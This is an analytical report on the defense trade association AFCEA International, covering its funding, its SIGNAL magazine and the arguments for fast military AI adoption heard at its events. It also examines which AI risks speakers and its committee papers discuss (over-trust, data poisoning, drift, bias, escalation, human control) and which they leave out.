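# AFCEA International and Defense Views of AI Risk and AI Adoption

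## What is AFCEA, and how could it influence what the defense community thinks about AI?

AFCEA International is a nonprofit membership association based in Fairfax, Virginia. It brings military officers and government officials together with the companies that sell them communications, computing and intelligence technology. It runs conferences, supports local chapters and publishes SIGNAL, a monthly magazine and news site. Military and corporate leaders founded it at a meeting on July 1, 1946, at Fraunces Tavern in New York, according to AFCEA's *From Legacy to Leadership* (2026). The Army's chief signal officer addressed the meeting, and the first president was David Sarnoff, a reserve brigadier general and an executive of the electronics company RCA. The group began as the Army Signal Association, became the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association in 1954, and shortened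 that to its present name in 2018.

AFCEA is a 501(c)(6) organization under US tax law, the category for chambers of commerce and business leagues, which exist to improve conditions for a line of business. Its separate scholarship foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity. GovEvents' event listing *WEST Conference and Exhibition* describes AFCEA as "non-lobbying". If that is right, any influence AFCEA has on what defense officials think about AI has to come through its meetings and publications.

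### Members and events

AFCEA has more than 30,000 individual members, more than 1,700 corporate members and about 140 chapters in some 30 countries, according to its brochure for prospective members, *Empowering Innovation. Connecting Leaders. Advancing Global Security* (2026). Its largest conference is WEST, a naval event in San Diego that it runs with the U.S. Naval Institute. TechNet Cyber, in Baltimore, draws the agencies that operate and defend the networks of the US Department of Defense (DoD). The Trump administration now calls DoD the Department of War. TechNet Augusta, in Georgia, serves the Army's cyber forces. AFCEA also runs the Intelligence and National Security Summit with the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), another association of officials and contractors.

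The attendance figures below come from AFCEA's *2026 Media Planner* (2026) and, for the summit, from INSA (2025).

| Event | Place | Attendance, 2025 | Military and government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEST | San Diego | 10,449 | 44% |
| TechNet Indo-Pacific | Honolulu | 4,618 | 44% |
| TechNet Cyber | Baltimore | 4,151 | 22% |
| Intelligence and National Security Summit | Washington area | more than 2,100 | not given |

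The planner exists to sell advertising, and at least one of its numbers looks odd. It puts 39% of the TechNet Cyber audience in academia, which seems high for a trade show. Most of the 2026 figures are forecasts. *WEST 2026* (2026), a planning note from the host city, anticipated 9,000 people in San Diego. AFCEA expected more than 5,000 at TechNet Cyber in June. Its outgoing president, Lawrence, reported record attendance there in a farewell column, *The Future's Bright for Our AFCEA Family*, but didn't give a number.

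### Who pays

Companies mostly pay for AFCEA's events. Service members and officials got into WEST free in 2026, while a contractor paid $945 as a member or $1,145 as a non-member, according to GovEvents. Exhibitors also pay for floor space. At TechNet Cyber the rate was $60 per square foot for corporate members, so a standard ten-by-ten-foot booth cost $6,000 before extras. AFCEA's sales page, *Why Exhibit and Sponsor at TechNet Cyber in 2026?*, invites companies to "Expand Your Sales Pipeline" and promises that government speakers will visit the exhibit floor. AFCEA also adds every attendee, including the officials who came in free, to a contact database. For $4,350 it will email an advertiser's message to about 20,000 of the people in it.

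AFCEA's revenue was $26.1 million in the year to September 2024, up from $17.6 million in 2018, according to the most recent tax data in ProPublica's *Armed Forces Communications And Electronics Association*. Program services, meaning the association's own activities, brought in 90.8% of the 2024 total, and contributions brought in nothing. The same data show how much AFCEA depends on in-person events. Revenue fell from $18.6 million in 2019 to about $13 million in each of the two pandemic years, then rose to $22.4 million in 2022. Conferences and meetings accounted for $10.8 million of the $23 million AFCEA spent in the year to September 2023, according to the copy of that year's filing in Siviq's *Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association International*.

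This is normal for a trade association, but it gives AFCEA a steady interest in military demand for new technology, including AI, because companies rent booths where they expect to find buyers.

### SIGNAL and its owner

SIGNAL has a combined print and digital paid circulation of just over 33,500, and its largest newsletter has about 34,000 subscribers. Half of SIGNAL's active-duty military readers are officers. AFCEA's newer advertising page, the *SIGNAL Media Planner*, gives this figure as "50% are active duty military officers", which is a much bigger claim and probably a mistake. A fifth of the industry readers are presidents, vice presidents or chief executives, and about a third are retired from the military or government and now do similar work for a company.

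AFCEA's magazine, SIGNAL, discloses who owns it. The subscription page, AFCEA's *SIGNAL Media*, promises "accurate, unbiased and ethical reporting" and then identifies SIGNAL as the association's official media. AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026), a report on an AI panel at the August 2026 intelligence summit, ends with a note that AFCEA co-hosts the summit and that SIGNAL is AFCEA's official outlet.

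It is harder to tell SIGNAL's reporting from its advertising. For $16,500, a company can buy a two-page feature on a topic it chooses, which a SIGNAL writer researches by interviewing the company's experts. For $6,825, a SIGNAL journalist will interview an executive on video, and the news site will run a summary article. The advertising terms require a "sponsored" tag in the code of outbound links, which is visible to search engines but not to readers. The terms also commit SIGNAL to following federal disclosure rules for the material it produces, but they don't specify how a paid feature will be labeled for readers. Before counting SIGNAL articles in favor of AI adoption as evidence of editorial opinion, a researcher would need to check which ones a vendor paid for.

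### The people who run it

Lt. Gen. Susan Lawrence led AFCEA as president from January 2022 to June 2026. According to SANS's *Susan Lawrence, USA (Ret.)*, she enlisted in 1972, became the Army's chief information officer in March 2011, and after retiring worked for two of the government's large consulting contractors, as a senior vice president at Booz Allen Hamilton and then a managing director at Accenture Federal Services. While at Accenture, she also wrote a monthly column for SIGNAL. She became vice chairwoman of AFCEA's board in June 2021. The presidency paid about $823,000 in the year to September 2024. She remains on the board as a permanent director.

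The successor, Lt. Gen. Bruce Crawford, took over in June 2026 after a very similar career. According to AFCEA, Crawford was also the Army's chief information officer, retired in 2020, and held senior posts at the engineering contractor Jacobs before becoming vice chair of AFCEA's board. AFCEA's *Lt. Gen. Bruce T. Crawford, USA (Ret.)* lists one of the industry jobs as senior vice president for strategic development, growth and sales.

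Serving executives of defense suppliers chair AFCEA's board. AFCEA (2024) announced Tamara Greenspan of Oracle as chair and a vice president of General Dynamics Information Technology as vice chair. The two chairs before Greenspan came from Leidos and CACI, according to AFCEA (2021). The board has 101 voting directors, more than twenty of them listed with a military rank, and is too large and varied to promote a single company's interests. The directors plausibly share a career spent buying and then selling military information technology, and a belief that the military should get more of it sooner.

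### Routes of influence

**Topics and speakers.** Officials set much of the program at AFCEA's events, and so help decide which questions a few thousand people spend three days on. For TechNet Augusta 2025, the Army Cyber Center of Excellence supplied eleven problem statements. One was about how to "rapidly adopt" machine learning for electronic attack, and another was about the obstacles vendors meet when they integrate AI. Dozens of written answers came in, and the best were presented on stage. The contents list of AFCEA's *TechNet 2025 Solutions Showcase* (2025) includes many companies and one national laboratory, but no universities or watchdog groups. Their absence is unsurprising, since the Army asked for products, but a format in which officials pose the problem and vendors propose the answer leaves little room for someone who thinks the Army should not automate a given task at all.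 The AI panel at the 2026 summit had a similar mix of speakers, with two defense officials, the head of an AI company, and a retired general who now runs his own firm as moderator.

**AFCEA brings buyers and sellers together.** U.S. Pacific Command's *AFCEA Event Highlights Mission-Ready AI and PMTEC's Role in Pacific Warfighting Readiness* (2026) describes an event titled "Mission-Ready AI" that AFCEA's Hawaii chapter held on a military base in August 2026. Jeff Bloom, a chapter officer, said that barriers before a contract often stifle communication between companies and the troops who would use their products, and that AFCEA can set up a place for them to talk. A Pacific Command program manager invited companies to test prototypes alongside operators during exercises. This route of influence has the most obvious practical stakes, because a conversation can lead to a trial and then to a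 purchase. Pacific Command's account does not name a company that accepted the invitation.

Most of the defense workforce did not attend the 2026 summit, so they rely on the write-up in AFCEA's magazine, SIGNAL. At the summit, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Army doctrine teaches a fire-support cell to handle 13 or 14 targets a day. In Operation Epic Fury, a recent US military campaign, he said the figure was "more than 1,000 a day, I mean 13,000 in 38 days". The second figure averages about 340 a day, so 1,000 may have been a peak. AFCEA printed both figures without comment and without asking how many of the targets were correctly identified. Readers therefore get a very strong impression of what AI did in that campaign, based entirely on Stanley's account.

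**Quotations for other outlets.** Senior officers speak on the record at AFCEA conferences, and trade publications such as DefenseScoop and Breaking Defense regularly base stories on their remarks. The military services also publish accounts, as the U.S. Navy (2026) did of Vice Adm. Vernazza's appearance at WEST. A remark can therefore reach people who don't read SIGNAL. Some of these stories would probably have appeared without AFCEA, because senior officers can make announcements elsewhere.

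**Committee papers.** AFCEA's volunteer committees of officials, executives and academics write white papers, which are the closest AFCEA comes to stating its own views. The Cyber Committee has covered AI in cybersecurity (Farrell, DeMeo and colleagues, *Navigating the Future of Cybersecurity with Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) and, with the engineering body IEEE and others, the security of cities that run on AI (AFCEA, *From the Desk of the Cyber Committee, February 2026*, 2026). Its most ambitious effort is a National Innovation Strategy of more than 100 pages, which AFCEA (2024) says sets five-year goals for all branches of the US government. The strategy's influence depends on whether anyone in government used it.

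### Forming opinion or passing it on

DoD had positions on AI well before most of these events. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, which call for its AI to be responsible (people exercise judgment and stay answerable), equitable (the department works to minimize unintended bias), traceable (staff understand the technology and can audit it), reliable (each system has defined uses and is tested for them) and governable (people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. In the order, he ranked the risk of adopting AI too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully pursue the aims its users intend.

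This makes it difficult to judge AFCEA's influence from a conference program. An officer who tells an AFCEA audience in August 2026 that AI must reach the troops faster may have picked up that view at AFCEA events over the years, or may be repeating the Secretary's order. The speech would sound the same either way. Passing on an opinion still has some influence, because contractors learn what to build and junior officials learn which views are safe to hold, but this is a different and smaller kind of power than changing what senior people believe.

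Three kinds of evidence could help show whether AFCEA forms the defense community's views on AI or passes them on. The first is timing. If an idea or distinctive phrase appeared in AFCEA's papers and panels before it appeared in official documents, ideally with a citation, that would suggest AFCEA helped form the view. The reverse order would suggest AFCEA passed it on. Statements made before January 2026 are better evidence of this than later ones. The second is a survey that asks attendees about AI before and after an event and asks similar officials who did not attend the same questions. Without that comparison group, enthusiasm among attendees shows little, because people who are keen on new technology are more likely to sign up. The third, and strongest, would be a case in which AFCEA's committees took a position that DoD did not hold and DoD then moved toward it.

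There seems to be no published study that measures AFCEA's influence on defense opinion, no public survey of its attendees' views on AI, no official document that cites one of its committee papers on AI, and no AI purchase that anyone has traced to one of its events. Some of this evidence may be missing only because nobody has looked for it, and conversations on an exhibit floor leave few records.

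The available evidence of AFCEA's influence is about selling. Crawford tells advertisers that SIGNAL's perspectives "influence purchasing decisions". A marketing manager at BMC Software says in AFCEA's brochure that a webinar led to follow-up meetings and calls. In a 2020 survey of members and subscribers, which AFCEA still quotes, more than half of the audience had acted on an advertisement in SIGNAL. That included buying or recommending a product, but also visiting the advertiser's website or mentioning the advertisement to a coworker.

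## How do AFCEA's events and SIGNAL argue for fast adoption?

AFCEA rarely argues for fast AI adoption in its own name. The officials and executives who speak at its events argue for it, and SIGNAL reports what they say, usually without quoting anyone who disagrees.

### Rivals and the cost of delay

One common argument is that adversaries will keep adopting AI whatever the United States does. A senior defense official used it at a 2023 AFCEA conference to reject a pause in AI development. NSWC Carderock's *Navy Leaders Emphasize Speed and a Unified Digital Ecosystem* (2026) quotes Vice Adm. Heidi Berg, who commands the Navy's cyber force, as saying that "the adversary is harnessing artificial intelligence". She was speaking in May 2026 at a symposium in Norfolk that the Navy ran in conjunction with AFCEA's East conference. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk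 in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army staff's head of communications and networks, asked a mostly industry audience at TechNet Augusta in August 2026 for better tools "every single day and every single week" to gain an edge over adversaries.

Rivals very likely are adopting AI, but that justifies haste more in some jobs than in others. AFCEA's *The Army Positions Its Networks, IT and Schoolhouse for a Complicated Future* reports that Maj. Gen. Jacqueline McPhail, who runs the Army's networks, told the same conference that they face 1.2 million cyberattacks a day. If attackers use AI to move faster, a defender who waits a year to adopt it could be in real trouble. A Marine officer at WEST 2026 gave writing course curricula as an example of work that AI can speed up, but it is harder to see how China would benefit if the Marine Corps kept doing that by hand.

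At WEST 2026, Tomer Atzili, the frontier AI lead in the Navy department's information office, said the department had traditionally focused on the "risk of action" and given less attention to the "risk of inaction", according to MeriTalk (2026). If it was slow, he said, "our adversaries are going to lap us". He asked officials to consider both risks and also wanted continuous testing of AI models. Hegseth had already gone further in his "AI-first" order, where he declared the risk of moving slowly the greater one.

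Lt. Gen. Melvin Carter, the Marine Corps' deputy commandant for information, told another WEST 2026 panel that people who learn AI will take the jobs of those who refuse to (AFCEA, 2026).

### Rules, reviews and slow buying

Stuart Wagner is chief information officer and chief data and AI officer for the Department of the Navy. At WEST 2026 he said that what he was doing on his personal computer was "mind-blowing", and that he couldn't try or even show it at work. According to AFCEA's *Artificial Intelligence May Affect Every Warfighting Function* (2026), he wanted to combine military data, for particular uses, with tools that are "often untrusted and not yet accredited". Such tools lack authorization, the security approval a system needs before it may run on a military network.

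A bad tool on Wagner's home computer mostly harms Wagner, but on a Navy network it could expose everyone else. A Marine Corps official raised this worry at the same conference. But strict rules do not always keep unapproved tools out. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at MIT's Project NANDA found workers at more than 90% of companies using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, often without approval, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. If military staff behave the same way, an approved tool may be safer than a ban. This is probably the best argument for Wagner's position, though he did not make it.

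By August 2026 DoD had addressed part of the complaint. Its GenAI.mil site offered Google's Gemini, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the intelligence summit that Grok and ChatGPT would follow "very, very soon", AFCEA reported. People were now frustrated about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said at TechNet Augusta on August 20 that much of the Army's policy makes no sense for agents. He also raised a problem that relaxing security rules would not fix, which is that demand for tokens, the units in which AI companies meter use, was growing faster than the Army's resources.

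Terry Halvorsen made the bluntest attack on caution, in Frankfurt on December 4, 2024. He was an IBM vice president for federal client development and a former chief information officer of the Navy department. He said officials were using risk management to rule out all risk, and so to refuse things. "We should ban the term 'no,'" he said, according to *Halvorsen's Headings*, a story in AFCEA's *TechNet Transatlantic 2024 Coverage* (2024). In the same talk he complained about a contract for AI that listed technical specifications but not the AI's purpose. Yet an official who rejected that contract would have been saying no, and Halvorsen would presumably have approved. His numbers were also loose. He said DoD uses about 5% of its data on its best days, which would leave 95% unused, but compared this to a company throwing away 85%.

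Halvorsen mainly criticized purchasing, and so did a panel at the intelligence summit on August 27, 2026. Tammy Griffith, the National Security Agency's senior acquisition executive, said that late budgets from Congress can leave her with only 65 days of funding for a contract awarded in October. Efstathia Fragogiannis, the CIA's chief procurement officer, said that bringing in technology could once take two to three years and that the agency's average purchase now takes about six months, according to AFCEA's *The U.S. Military's Achilles' Heel*. She compared a slow case from the past with a current average, so the real improvement may be smaller. About 90% of CIA purchases now skip what she called "burdensome bureaucratic reviews". The article doesn't say what problems those reviews used to catch. A vice president of the contractor CACI moderated the panel, which also included a counselor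 to the data company Palantir and the chief executive of a software supplier.

### Lawrence's 2019 column

Susan Lawrence, later AFCEA's president, made a gentler case in her 2019 SIGNAL article *AI Is Ready Now, and the Defense Department Must Get Ready*. She conceded that much of the earlier excitement about AI had been hype, but argued that this time was different because computers had become fast enough, and data plentiful enough, for machines to learn patterns from examples. She also warned against expecting AI to solve problems "out of the box with minimal risk" or to work across broad areas.

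Lawrence advised managers to start with small steps, involve the workforce early, recruit people who know data science, and develop a set of "experienced partners" who can deploy AI on a large scale. She was working for Accenture Federal Services at the time, and contractors like it sell the kind of help her last recommendation describes. SIGNAL printed her job title under the column, so readers could see her commercial interest. The advice may still be sound. Hiring in-house experts would, if anything, make the military less dependent on firms like Accenture, and starting small limits the damage when a system fails.

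### Does the risk of inaction justify speed?

Atzili is right that delay can do harm, but concluding that the military should hurry requires estimates of how much harm the delay does, how often fielded systems fail, and how much harm a failure does.

Suppose a unit can either start using an AI tool today to sort sensor alerts or test it for six more months, and that testing would catch every serious failure. If the unit waits, it loses the tool's benefits for those months. If it starts now, its average loss is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the harm that failure would cause.

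| Invented case | Cost of waiting | Chance of failure | Cost of failure | Average cost of starting now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $12 million | 10% | $50 million | $5 million | Start now |
| Failure costs more | $12 million | 10% | $200 million | $20 million | Test first |
| Failure is likelier | $12 million | 30% | $50 million | $15 million | Test first |
| Waiting costs less | $3 million | 10% | $50 million | $5 million | Test first |

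Changing any one of the three numbers can reverse the decision. With the costs in the top row, the two choices are equal when the chance of failure is 24%. If testing caught only half the failures in the second row, waiting would save $10 million on average and cost $12 million, so the unit should start now. Advocates of speed could fairly use this against slow tests that find little.

The speakers provide very little evidence for weighing the value of speed against the risk of failure. MeriTalk's account of Atzili's remarks contains no figures. Capt. Christopher Clark, an AI lead for the Marine Corps, said at WEST 2026 that AI had cut the time to write one course curriculum by 93%. As evidence of quality, he offered his own judgment that it was "actually a pretty good curriculum". Stanley's count of targets in Operation Epic Fury also measures output. These figures are only part of an estimate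 of what speed is worth, and the published accounts give no failure rates for fielded systems or estimates of the damage failures cause. Some of those numbers may be classified, but Hegseth's order (Department of War, 2026) does not call for them either. It calls for monthly reporting on how fast the department's leading AI projects deploy, and for measures of usage and "mission impact".

### Speed and responsible use as a false choice

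Two former defense officials, including former Pentagon AI chief Radha Iyengar Plumb, argue that the military can adopt AI faster and still use it responsibly. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) say a "false dichotomy" between the two has helped keep DoD stuck in small trials. They argue that DoD already has guardrails, including human oversight and clear accountability, so worries about military AI are a poor reason to hold back tools that work. Their example is a program to link data across military command centers, which reached a basic working version in eighteen months and went into use worldwide six months later.

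The advocates of fast adoption are certainly right about some delays. Late budgets and needless paperwork hold up purchases without making the products any safer, and the military could remove both and lose nothing. A security test also takes time, but it may find a fault.

Plumb and Horowitz favor speed and end by urging the Pentagon to "push the go button", but their case depends on the guardrails staying in place. Less than five months after they wrote, Hegseth's order listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. The order could lead to quicker testing or to less of it. Less testing would make it much harder to have both speed and responsible use.

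### Doubts from the same stages

Some AFCEA speakers question whether the hurried projects are worth having. Lauren Knausenberger, a former chief information officer of the Air Force department, told the Rocky Mountain Cyberspace Symposium in February 2026 that 90% of companies fail to get a return on their AI projects. She also complained of "AI slop". She was a director of the battery maker EnerSys and had announced in November 2025 that she would leave the contractor SAIC, where she was chief innovation officer. AFCEA's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives no source for the 90%, but there are several candidates:

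- The Project NANDA study of July 2025 found that 95% of organizations saw no measurable effect on profit and loss. According to PPC Land, the researchers examined more than 300 public AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders.
- A survey by the software company Wallaroo.AI and the research firm NewtonX has the exact number. As Bailey, in *Despite skyrocketing demand, only 10% of AI initiatives are delivering substantial ROI*, describes it, 90% of AI projects bring no substantial return. It covered only 100 decision-makers, and it counts projects, where Knausenberger spoke of companies.
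- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, in *Firm Data on AI*, found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. Executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. A firm could report no such effect and still have made money on a particular project.

Knausenberger was probably rounding a figure she had read, and the first study is the best known. None of these surveys measured military AI, where the return isn't profit. They may also have become outdated quickly, since Wagner said at WEST 2026 that change had sped up in the previous two or three months. Still, the figure is directly relevant to the risk of inaction, because an organization loses nothing by postponing a project that would have returned nothing. Knausenberger herself uses AI "all the time" and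 concluded that the best projects are the "very focused" ones. Lawrence had said much the same seven years earlier.

Robert Keisler, director of data science and AI at Naval Information Warfare Center Atlantic, was harsher about the Navy's own habits. "We do AI for AI's sake," he said on Atzili's panel at WEST 2026, adding that nobody asks why a task needs AI. He wanted the department to set measures of effectiveness before approving a use, which would supply some of the numbers that the argument for speed lacks. Six months later at TechNet Augusta, Rey assured companies that the Army's effort was "not just AI for AI's sake" and then asked for their help. He said the purpose was mission outcomes, but SIGNAL's report includes no measure of them.

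### SIGNAL's coverage in August 2026

SIGNAL printed Knausenberger's doubts in full, and its writer added that it was not yet clear where AI delivers value. Its reports from the August 2026 summit were more one-sided. Greg Ryckman, an adviser to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the summit that intelligence must be "fast enough to be relevant" and still accurate. According to ClearanceJobs (2026), he also warned that analysts who rely on AI too early may never gain the expertise to challenge it, much as a driver who has always followed a navigation system can't spot a bad route. AFCEA's *Increasing the Pace and Agility of Intelligence* (2026) included the remark about accuracy and closed with Ryckman's advice to "lean in", but left out his warning about expertise.

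SIGNAL covered the summit's AI panel in a similar way. In its summary, AFCEA's co-host INSA (2026) lists explainability, source verification and human judgment among the panel's themes. SIGNAL's article mentions none of these and focuses on new platforms, training and recruitment. However, two articles are a small sample, and limited space may explain the omissions.

One SIGNAL headline from TechNet Augusta mentioned risk. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, described a "delicate dance" between speed, scale and risk in using AI agents to defend the Army's networks. He said humans still answered for every risk. Other stories treated adoption mainly as progress. AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) reported that the Army had begun feeding more than 1,600 databases into VICTOR, an AI tool for finding lessons from past operations, and planned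 to begin releasing it in October. The article does not include how the Army will check the tool's answers.

Eubank's choices followed the official push less closely than SIGNAL's coverage suggests. His command has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of the cost of tokens, he said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). Hegseth ordered the department to have the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

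## Which AI risks do they discuss, and which do they leave out?

AFCEA's speakers and SIGNAL's writers often discuss reliability, mostly as a matter of security or good data. They also bring up human control, usually as a reassurance, and they say very little about bias or escalation. Web searches found no SIGNAL articles devoted to bias, escalation, nuclear command or autonomous weapons, though the searches may have missed some.

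### Over-trust and the robot study

Lawrence's early 2025 president's column, *Trusting AI and All War Fighting Technologies*, opened with an experiment on over-trust, or relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 people follow a robot guide and then face a mock fire with artificial smoke and alarms. All 26 followed the robot in the emergency, even though half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

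A hidden researcher steered the robot, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). In some runs it led people into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one. When the smoke alarm went off, it pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. The institute reports 42 volunteers, most of them college students. Presumably 16 of the 42 took part in smaller follow-up tests. In one of those tests the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

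Only 13 of the 26 had seen the robot make mistakes beforehand. With no refusals among 13 people, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 20%, at the 95% confidence level. The setting also matters, since *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people did not follow a faulty robot in the same team's earlier virtual tests. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which people could follow either a robot or a crowd running to a different exit, and most followed the crowd. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the original researchers also wondered whether their volunteers were just being polite or thought the experiment required them to follow. The study is good evidence that people can over-trust a machine under pressure, but weak evidence of how often trained soldiers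 would.

Lawrence describes people who trusted a faulty Georgia Tech robot too much, but she draws a lesson about the opposite problem, too little trust. She writes that "trust remains a challenge" and argues that AI will never fully gain warfighters' confidence without cybersecurity. Nobody had hacked the robot, so better cybersecurity would not have protected the people who followed it. The researchers made a more relevant suggestion, to study how a robot could signal how much trust it deserves.

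SIGNAL had described the danger more accurately nine years earlier. According to the subheading of AFCEA's *Researchers Uncover Surprising Trust Issues with Rescue Robots* (2016), people "place too much faith in robotic systems". The article mostly repeated the institute's announcement, but it left out a researcher's suggestion that the more important question might be how to stop people from trusting rescue robots too much.

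Other speakers have recognized over-trust as a problem, including Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, who warned an AFCEA audience about chatbots in 2023. Randall Sharo, chief technology officer of U.S. Fleet Cyber Command, told a security panel at WEST 2026 that some people will "cede responsibility to the model" while others will resist it entirely, MeriTalk reported. He proposed educating the workforce. That may help, but half of the robot study's main group followed the robot even though they had just seen it perform badly. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, puts more weight on design and proposes command structures that preserve human judgment.

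### Why one authorization is not enough

Daniel Corbin, a technical director at Marine Corps headquarters, told the same WEST panel that his team puts AI through the security certification it uses for traditional IT systems. The team checks whether only authorized people can see the data, whether users can trust that data, and whether it is available when they need it. MeriTalk reported continuing worries about attackers who inject data into a model or manipulate it after deployment.

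A certification describes a system as it was when someone tested it. Ordinary software usually behaves the same way until someone changes it, but an AI model's answers also depend on its training data and the data it receives. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data so that the model makes a mistake the attacker chose. Mislabeled pictures of one vehicle, for example, might teach a model to overlook that vehicle, and the model could still pass a general accuracy test.

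Model drift can happen without an attacker. A model performs worse as the world changes and no longer resembles its training data. If an enemy repaints its trucks, a detector may start to miss them even though nobody has touched the detector's code and its paperwork is still in order.

Gaurang Dave, chief technology officer of Marine Corps Systems Command, said that authorization is "not a finish line" and wanted continuous monitoring and patching for as long as a system is in use. He also said that many AI products arrive with little visibility into how they work. Monitoring partly addresses this, because testers can check a model's answers without knowing how it produced them.

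Suppose a detector finds 95% of targets when it is authorized and then loses one percentage point a month. A yearly review would find it at 83%. A monthly test that required at least 90% would catch the decline in the sixth month. But the monthly test needs fresh cases with known answers, which could be hard to get during a war. It would also miss a poisoned response that none of the test cases triggered. MeriTalk's account does not give the accuracy below which the Marine Corps would take a system off the network.

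Some companies are selling AI as part of the answer. The contents list of AFCEA's *TNCyber 2026 Innovation Showcase* (2026) includes one firm offering AI agents for continuous authorization and another offering faster approvals with "No Sacrifices to Security". GovEvents' *Containing AI at the Tactical Edge* (2026) advertises a webinar moderated by SIGNAL's director of digital news, in which both speakers worked for Owl Cyber Defense. It presents an architecture that pairs one AI with another on a more secure network, partly to protect against manipulation. These products may work, but their sellers have an obvious reason to focus on the risks their products address.

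### The Cyber Committee's white paper

AFCEA's fullest discussion of AI risk is probably the Cyber Committee's October 2024 white paper. In it, Farrell and colleagues treat AI mainly as a security tool and then as a target for attackers. The main text has only a few lines on how AI may go wrong without an attacker's help, which mention hallucinations, spurious results and "unforeseen failures" in AI-assisted software development.

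An appendix that begins on page 36 lists the dangers in detail. It covers compliance with the laws of war, accountability for what an AI does, malfunctions, and the critical failures that overreliance on AI could cause. It also includes an arms race, escalation, shifts in the balance of power and unforeseen harm to civilians.

The paper's first recommendation to military leaders is "Embrace AI Integration", including autonomous systems and drones. It also recommends adopting zero-trust security, which checks every access request even from inside a network, working with the AI industry, and setting up AI governance. The governance measures are appointing chief AI officers, promoting AI literacy, and carrying out regular impact assessments. AI literacy is the closest thing to a remedy for overreliance in the paper, which does not specify what error rate is acceptable or when a commander should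 leave AI out of a task.

The paper's examples are also one-sided. In all eleven case studies, eight about companies and three about governments, AI improves security or catches fraud. A case study of a failed deployment would have been more useful to readers who want to avoid failures.

### Bias

A biased model makes errors consistently in one direction, often because its training data represent some people or situations badly. Farrell and colleagues define bias in a glossary and recommend nondiscrimination to policymakers, but they don't mention bias in their recommendations for military leaders.

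AFCEA's *Making Sure AI Is Ethical*, an undated report on a virtual symposium, comes closer to discussing the subject. It appears to date from mid-2021, because it describes the Pentagon's strategy for linking the services' data and command systems as newly approved. Melvin Greer, an Intel chief data scientist, proposed involving a wider range of people. He spoke of working in forums with sociologists, ethicists and religious leaders, and quoted the saying "If it's not diverse, it's not ethical".

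Later speakers talked more about data quality. Joel Dillon, a Booz Allen Hamilton executive, said AI is "pretty dumb if it's not trained the right way", according to AFCEA's *AI/ML, More Than Buzzword Bingo* (2023). Dillon wanted the military to send back relevant data quickly to train new algorithms. At an Army technology event in 2026, an Army data scientist stressed the need for a plan to collect information, AFCEA reported. Better data fixes some kinds of bias, but if patrols photograph suspects in only one district, more pictures from the same patrols will make the model more confident about that district without making it fairer.

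Slides that AFCEA posted from TechNet Augusta 2025 list antisemitic and racist output from xAI's chatbot Grok as a significant concern about safety and reliability. A year later, AFCEA reported Cameron Stanley's announcement that Grok was coming to the Pentagon's AI site, but did not mention the earlier output or ask what had changed.

### Escalation

The white paper takes escalation seriously in one place, its discussion of autonomous cyber defense agents, which are programs that can respond to an attack on their own. It warns that these agents need "precise calibration" to avoid unintended escalation. Such escalation could occur if a defensive agent disabled a server in another country, and that country's own agent treated this as an attack and responded before an official on either side knew about it.

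Farrell and colleagues propose policy frameworks, updated military doctrine and international standards as remedies. Their recommendations to military leaders include no specific measures against escalation, such as limits on what an agent may do abroad or a way for rivals to clear up a mistake. The paper also doesn't discuss research that has used war games to study how AI models behave in a crisis.

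In her 2025 column *Innovation and Modernization for the Intelligence Community*, Lawrence drew on an interview with the technology investor Gilman Louie to suggest that AI might produce self-improving code within two years. She wrote that even a small lead over a rival country could then bring a disproportionate advantage. If that is right, the country that is behind has a strong reason to rush or to interfere with the leader. The column discusses neither possibility, nor whether people could still control self-improving code, and concludes that the intelligence agencies should innovate "relentlessly".

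Elsewhere, defense officials do discuss the most dangerous case, the use of AI in nuclear command. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want AI to speed up decisions and relay orders. They stressed that a machine alone would never decide to use a nuclear weapon. Even so, it is unclear whether a person can make a good decision with a faulty AI summary and very little time.

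### Human control

Capt. Christopher Clark of the Marine Corps said at WEST 2026 that AI was making human workflows faster and that whether people would be "on the loop or in the loop" was "yet to be determined", AFCEA reported. A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the system and can step in, so the action goes ahead if that person is distracted or too slow. Clark named maneuver, fires (attacks with weapons such as artillery), defense and resupply as the main areas of work. Whether a person must approve an action matters far more for fires than for resupply.

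Farrell and colleagues list autonomous weapons as an opportunity and say AI enables systems that "can operate without human intervention". Their examples are surveillance and reconnaissance, which are much less worrying than autonomous weapons. Elsewhere they list combat as one of the missions of AI-enabled drones, but they don't say which decisions a person should still make.

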